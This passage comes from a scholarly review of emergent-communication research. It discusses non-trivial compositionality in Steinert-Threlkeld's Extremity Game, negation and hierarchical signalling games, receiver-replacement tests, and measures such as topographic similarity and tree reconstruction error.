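On the superlative reading, A0 means the object with the lowest degree of size, which is L. On the intersective reading, A0 fits both K and L, since K is extreme in size and also the lowest in lightness. The original experiment contains no contexts of this kind, so we cannot tell from the players' success which reading is right.

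The design of the Attentional Receiver makes the superlative reading the better description of how it interprets messages. If A leads it to choose size, its second stage gets only the sizes 9, 1, 5 and 4. That stage has no access to K's lightness, so the receiver should pick L. Since triviality is defined in terms of interpretation, the claim of non-trivial composition holds up. The varying contexts alone do not establish this claim; it also depends on Steinert-Threlkeld's design of a receiver that selects one property before it uses the polarity signal.

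Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020) later used contexts like the one above, though for a different purpose, in *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals*. They distinguish the original "strict" contexts from "non-strict" ones, in which an object can be extreme on several properties or on none. Their networks did much worse in non-strict contexts than in strict ones. With five properties, ten objects and both players seeing the same objects, success fell from about 64% to 33%, where chance is 10%.

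Lan and colleagues found no compositional structure in the messages in either case. But their results do not show which of the two readings is correct, because their networks had no attention mechanism and sent points in a continuous two-dimensional space, with no separate polarity signal to interpret.

### What the design supplies

Steinert-Threlkeld acknowledges that he built the signals' syntactic roles into the model. Polarity signals can act on dimension signals because of the order of the receiver's two stages, and he suggests that in a more general model the signals could specialise into these roles by themselves. He would like to see similar languages emerge when players send plain sequences of symbols, with penalties for long messages and large vocabularies. He leaves open which penalties and biases would be enough, and whether one explanation could cover every form of non-trivial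 composition.

The workshop version adds some narrower limitations. The Attentional Receiver uses hard attention, so it picks one property and discards the others. Steinert-Threlkeld proposes trying soft attention, which gives every property some weight. The definition of a context also ensures that every property is useful in every round, so the networks never have to learn which properties matter. He thinks a more thorough search for good training settings might make learning more reliable with three or more properties.

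Rose (2021), in *Toward the Emergence of Quantifiers*, a master's thesis that Steinert-Threlkeld supervised, calls the result a convincing example of non-trivial compositionality. But Rose objects that this compositionality emerges only because the model constrains the receiver's architecture and the available messages, not because of a more general pressure on communication. This is a serious limitation for an account of how function words evolved. A general pressure, such as a penalty for long messages, could have acted on many kinds of early communicators, whereas the Attentional Receiver's two stages suit this game.

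Attention itself is a less specialised assumption. *Emergent Communication with Attention* (2023) reports that attention mechanisms in the speaker, the listener or both helped them develop a more compositional language in a game about images. The order of the stages therefore needs more justification than any other part of the design. One signal directs attention, and the other then applies to whatever is left.

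## The paper's place in research on emergent communication

### Other routes to function words

Steinert-Threlkeld's earlier negation game, from 2016, has even more built into it than the Extremity Game. It has $2n$ states but only $n$ ordinary signals, plus a negation signal. Each state has another as its negation, as "safe" might be the negation of "dangerous". The sender can name the current state directly, or send the negation signal followed by the signal for that state's negation.

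Suppose the states are hot, cold, wet and dry, and that A has come to mean "hot" and B "wet". When the state is cold, the sender sends the negation signal and then A. The receiver draws an act from its A urn, by now probably the act for "hot", and performs the act for the opposite state instead.

Players who never used negation would have enough signals for only half the states, so they could win at most half the time. Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts report in *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020) that players in the 2016 game won more often than that after 10,000 rounds of urn learning. Their success rate fell from 0.851 to 0.605 as $n$ rose from 2 to 8, so their advantage over playing without negation was small with sixteen states ($n = 8$).

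The negation signal in this game changes what the receiver does with the other signal, so the composition is not conjunction. But the players know from the start which signal is negation and what it does. In a variant, they have to learn what it does by choosing from a short list of operations. LaCroix remarks that Steinert-Threlkeld was less concerned with how compositional signals arise than with why they might.

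Todd and colleagues made the players learn which signal is negation. There are $n+1$ signals, all alike at first. In each round, the sender and receiver each pick one to treat as negation, favouring those that have brought rewards before. If a two-signal message contains the receiver's pick, the receiver negates the other signal. Otherwise, it can't parse the message and acts on one of the two signals at random.

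The players also belonged to populations of two or five, in which everyone both sent and received. The table gives each run's highest success rate, averaged over ten runs.

| Players | 8 states ($n=4$) | 16 states ($n=8$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.931 | 0.877 |
| 5 | 0.935 | 0.835 |

The ceiling without negation is still 0.5, because each player sets one signal aside in every round, which leaves $n$ signals for $2n$ states. These populations had clearly learned to use negation. Their scores are higher than the 2016 scores even though the game is harder, but the two sets of results are not comparable, because Todd and colleagues report peak scores, gave their players much more practice, and periodically shrank the accumulated rewards so that players could escape bad habits.

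Neural networks could also learn negation. They were less successful when players had to learn both which signal was negation and what it did, but some populations still managed it. Even then, the players chose among operations that the researchers had supplied.

Barrett and colleagues instead used a hierarchical game, in which two basic senders see an animal, such as a black dog, and the receiver needs to know its colour, its species or both. An executive sender learns which of the two should speak, and an executive receiver learns whether to act on the colour, the species or both. Each signal lowers the payoff, and with a suitable penalty, 97.5% of runs ended with nearly perfect communication that used no more signals than necessary.

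Barrett and colleagues describe the composition in their game as closely allied with conjunction, but they report one flawed language with a more interesting kind of term. One sender's signals named the colour. The other's distinguished "white dog or black cat" from "white cat or black dog", so they were useless alone but identified the animal once the receiver knew the colour. Barrett and colleagues compare such terms to the English "only". However, the language has the same structure as the scrambled code for running and sleeping dogs and cats, and it can also be read intersectively, because the only white animal in "white dog or black cat" is the white dog.

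These games all depend on special machinery for combining signals rather than the kind of general pressure that Rose found missing from the Extremity Game, such as a penalty for long messages or large vocabularies. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) surveys about ten years of research on languages that neural networks invent, and its evidence on such penalties is mixed. Mordatch and Abbeel's reward for a small vocabulary made their agents' language more compositional. Luna and colleagues penalised long messages as well, and their agents became worse at describing unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape. Bailey and colleagues think the penalty on length explains the difference. Neither experiment was about function words, but a penalty on length might be especially harmful to them, since leaving out "the" or "did" is an easy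 way to shorten a sentence.

### Whether the receiver understands the parts

LaCroix asks what the receiver in Barrett's two-sender game would do if one sender replaced a signal with a new one, to show that the receiver treats each pair of signals as a single signal.

Freeborn illustrates the argument with a professor's clothes. One sender says "dress" or "suit", the other says "red" or "blue", and the receiver has learned to respond correctly to all four combinations. The second sender then replaces "red" with "rouge", which the receiver has never heard. Someone who understood the parts would still know that "rouge dress" describes a dress. Barrett's receiver has urns only for pairs, so it starts a new urn for "rouge dress" and chooses among the four outfits at random.

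The information measure from the two-state game shows how much information the receiver loses. Each outfit has a prior probability of 1/4. Before the replacement, every message raised the probability of one outfit to 1 and so carried 2 bits. If "rouge dress" leaves the receiver with two equally likely dresses, it carries $\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4} = 1$ bit.

| Message | Receiver that learns only pairs | Receiver that understands the parts |
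|---|---|---|
| rouge dress | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| rouge suit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| blue dress | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| blue suit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Average | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

A receiver that understands the parts should lose half a bit on average, but Barrett's receiver loses a full bit. LaCroix concludes that solving the problem requires a game with a different structure, such as the hierarchical one, rather than a better learning rule.

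Freeborn accepts the diagnosis but keeps the game and changes the receiver. His "minimalist" receiver has an urn for each individual signal. After a successful round with "red dress", it adds a ball for that outfit to both the "red" urn and the "dress" urn. If it pooled the two urns and drew a ball, it would be right only about half the time, because the "red" urn also holds balls for the red suit and the "dress" urn holds balls for the blue dress. Freeborn therefore gives it a rule that strongly favours the outfit with the most balls overall. In his simulation, replacing a signal after 50,000 rounds made this receiver lose almost exactly half a bit of information.

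He also tried a "generalist" receiver, which keeps records for both single signals and whole messages. It loses almost one bit, like Barrett's receiver, if it treats every message containing a new signal as entirely new. It loses about half a bit if it treats the new signal as having no effect on what it has learned about the old ones.

A large loss of information in the replacement test does not prove that a receiver failed to learn the parts. Both versions of the generalist have learned what "dress" means by the time "rouge" appears, and they differ only in whether they use that knowledge when they meet an unfamiliar word. The conclusion about Barrett's receiver is safer, since it cannot store the meaning of a single signal.

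Neither LaCroix nor Freeborn ran the test on the Extremity Game, and neither cites anyone who did. LaCroix restates the three assumptions behind the limitative result and notes that Steinert-Threlkeld's model drops the fixed set of states, but does not discuss how its receivers interpret their messages. Freeborn goes further and says that his arguments suggest the model's networks learn genuinely compositional information. He reasons that neural networks were developed to learn such complex information.

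That reason is too general, because the Basic Receiver is also a neural network and nothing in its design makes it give either signal a meaning of its own. The Attentional Receiver's two stages are a much better reason.

If a sender using the superlative code replaces 1, which means "highest", with a new signal, a receiver that has learned that A refers to size should ideally still use size to narrow four circles to the largest and the smallest. That would keep 1 of the 2 bits. In practice, the result would also depend on how the network handled a signal it had never trained on, as it did for the generalist.

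Even a good result would not show whether the composition was trivial. A receiver that read the code intersectively would also keep 1 bit. Freeborn's receivers pass the test, though they only combine a colour with a garment.

### Measuring non-trivial composition

Korbak and colleagues suggest that non-trivial compositionality has received little attention partly because researchers cannot measure progress towards it. To find out which existing measures would detect it, they hand-wrote nine protocols for describing objects by colour and shape, six of which were meant to be non-trivially compositional.

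| Protocol | How it works |
|---|---|
| Trivially compositional | one symbol for the colour and one for the shape |
| Order-sensitive | the same symbol means "blue" in first place and "square" in second |
| Negation | there is a symbol for "box", and circles are "not box" |
| Context-sensitive | the message gives the colour, the shape or both, as the receiver requires |
| Rotated | colours and shapes have numbers, and the symbols give the difference and the sum of the two numbers |
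| Entangled | like the rotated protocol, but the numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock |
| Diagonal | one symbol gives the sum of the numbers, and the other picks out one of the pairs with that sum |
| Holistic | every object has its own arbitrary message |
| Random | symbols are random, so two objects may share a message |

They scored these protocols with seven measures. The one most relevant to later work is topographic similarity, which is high when similar objects have similar messages. It is the rank correlation, across all pairs of objects, between the number of attributes on which two objects differ and the number of changes needed to turn one object's message into the other's. In the trivial protocol, a blue square and a blue circle differ in one attribute, and their messages differ in one symbol. In the rotated protocol, changing the shape alters both the sum and the difference,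 and therefore both symbols, so the score is low even though the protocol follows a strict rule.

To compute tree reconstruction error, the researcher first specifies how each object is built from simpler concepts, for example that a blue square combines "blue" and "square". A program then gives every concept a list of numbers, combines the lists using a fixed type of rule, and adjusts the numbers until the combined lists predict the actual messages as closely as possible. The score is the remaining error, and a small error means the protocol is close to compositional.

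This was the only measure that rated all six non-trivial protocols as highly compositional. Most of the others, including topographic similarity, did so only for the simplest protocol. Korbak and colleagues also trained a receiver on 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest. It generalised poorly with five of the six non-trivial protocols, possibly because the network was too limited to learn them.

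Tree reconstruction error worked with a simple linear rule for combining concepts, but when Korbak and colleagues replaced that rule with a small neural network, the error was low even for the random and holistic protocols. The principle of compositionality has the same weakness, because it also depends on which combining rules are allowed.

Korbak and colleagues take the term "non-trivial" from Steinert-Threlkeld, but their classification also conflicts with his proof. The order-sensitive, rotated and diagonal protocols all give each object its own two-symbol message, so they meet the three assumptions of the limitative result and are trivially compositional. The holistic protocol would count as trivially compositional too. In the proof, a symbol can stand for whatever set of objects it occurs with, while Korbak and colleagues start from the concepts of colour and shape and examine how the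 symbols relate to them. Their approach is closer to what most people mean by a compositional language, but the researcher has to choose the concepts in advance.

We can also apply topographic similarity to the two codes from the Extremity Game if we describe each target by its property and its end of the scale. In the superlative code, the smallest and largest circles differ in one respect, and their messages, A0 and A1, differ in one signal. The differences match in this way for all six pairs of targets, so the code scores 1. The maximally separating code scores −0.5. The measure would therefore distinguish what the two receivers learned, but it would not show that the superlative code is non-trivial, because the orderly code for running and sleeping dogs and cats, which works by conjunction, also scores 1. Tree reconstruction error likewise gives good scores to both trivial and non-trivial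 protocols.

Bailey and colleagues acknowledge Korbak and colleagues' finding and call methods like tree reconstruction error the most direct and reliable where researchers can use them. They still recommend topographic similarity and generalisation to new combinations as the field's standard measures, because researchers increasingly want agents to communicate about realistic material such as photographs, for which nobody has a definitive list of concepts or knows how to combine them. The two measures are also already the most common, each appearing in 26 of the 35 studies that the survey tabulates.

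Bailey and colleagues want to extend topographic similarity to handle synonyms and free word order, for example by ignoring symbol order when comparing messages. This would not help much with function words, because "happy" and "not happy" would still look alike even though one negates the other. If the field adopts these standards, a language with negation could still score worse than one that only lists attributes.

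The survey's treatment of Steinert-Threlkeld's paper shows how little his experiment has influenced this area. Its tables include the experiment, but its discussion covers only the limitative result, which it misstates. It says that trivial composition takes the union of the symbols' meanings, which would make "red dress" apply to fire engines and blue dresses. The paper says that it takes their intersection. The survey then suggests that function words may require more natural and sophisticated games, without mentioning that the paper presents a game designed to produce them.

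*Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (Gilberti, Storks and Dai, 2026) continues research on grammatical marking, but studies word endings rather than function words. An example is the Spanish *-amos*, which marks first person, plural and present tense at once. The sender has to communicate one of 42 roots together with a few grammatical attributes, such as one with two possible values and one with three. It has only eight characters and nine places to put them, so it must combine meaningless characters into meaningful units, much as human languages build words out of sounds.

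Gilberti and colleagues detect endings like *-amos* by treating two attributes as one and recalculating topographic similarity. If the score is at least as high as before, they count the language as fusing the attributes. The networks mostly fused grammatical attributes with one another and kept them separate from the root, as natural languages do. In another experiment, a constraint modelled on ease of pronunciation made the networks more likely to string units together instead of interleaving them.

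This work models the form of grammatical markers more realistically than the Extremity Game does, but not their meaning. The receiver has to recover a root and a list of attributes from a fixed set of possibilities. It can do this by combining the meanings of the parts through conjunction, so even a tense marker in this game would be a content word by Steinert-Threlkeld's definition.
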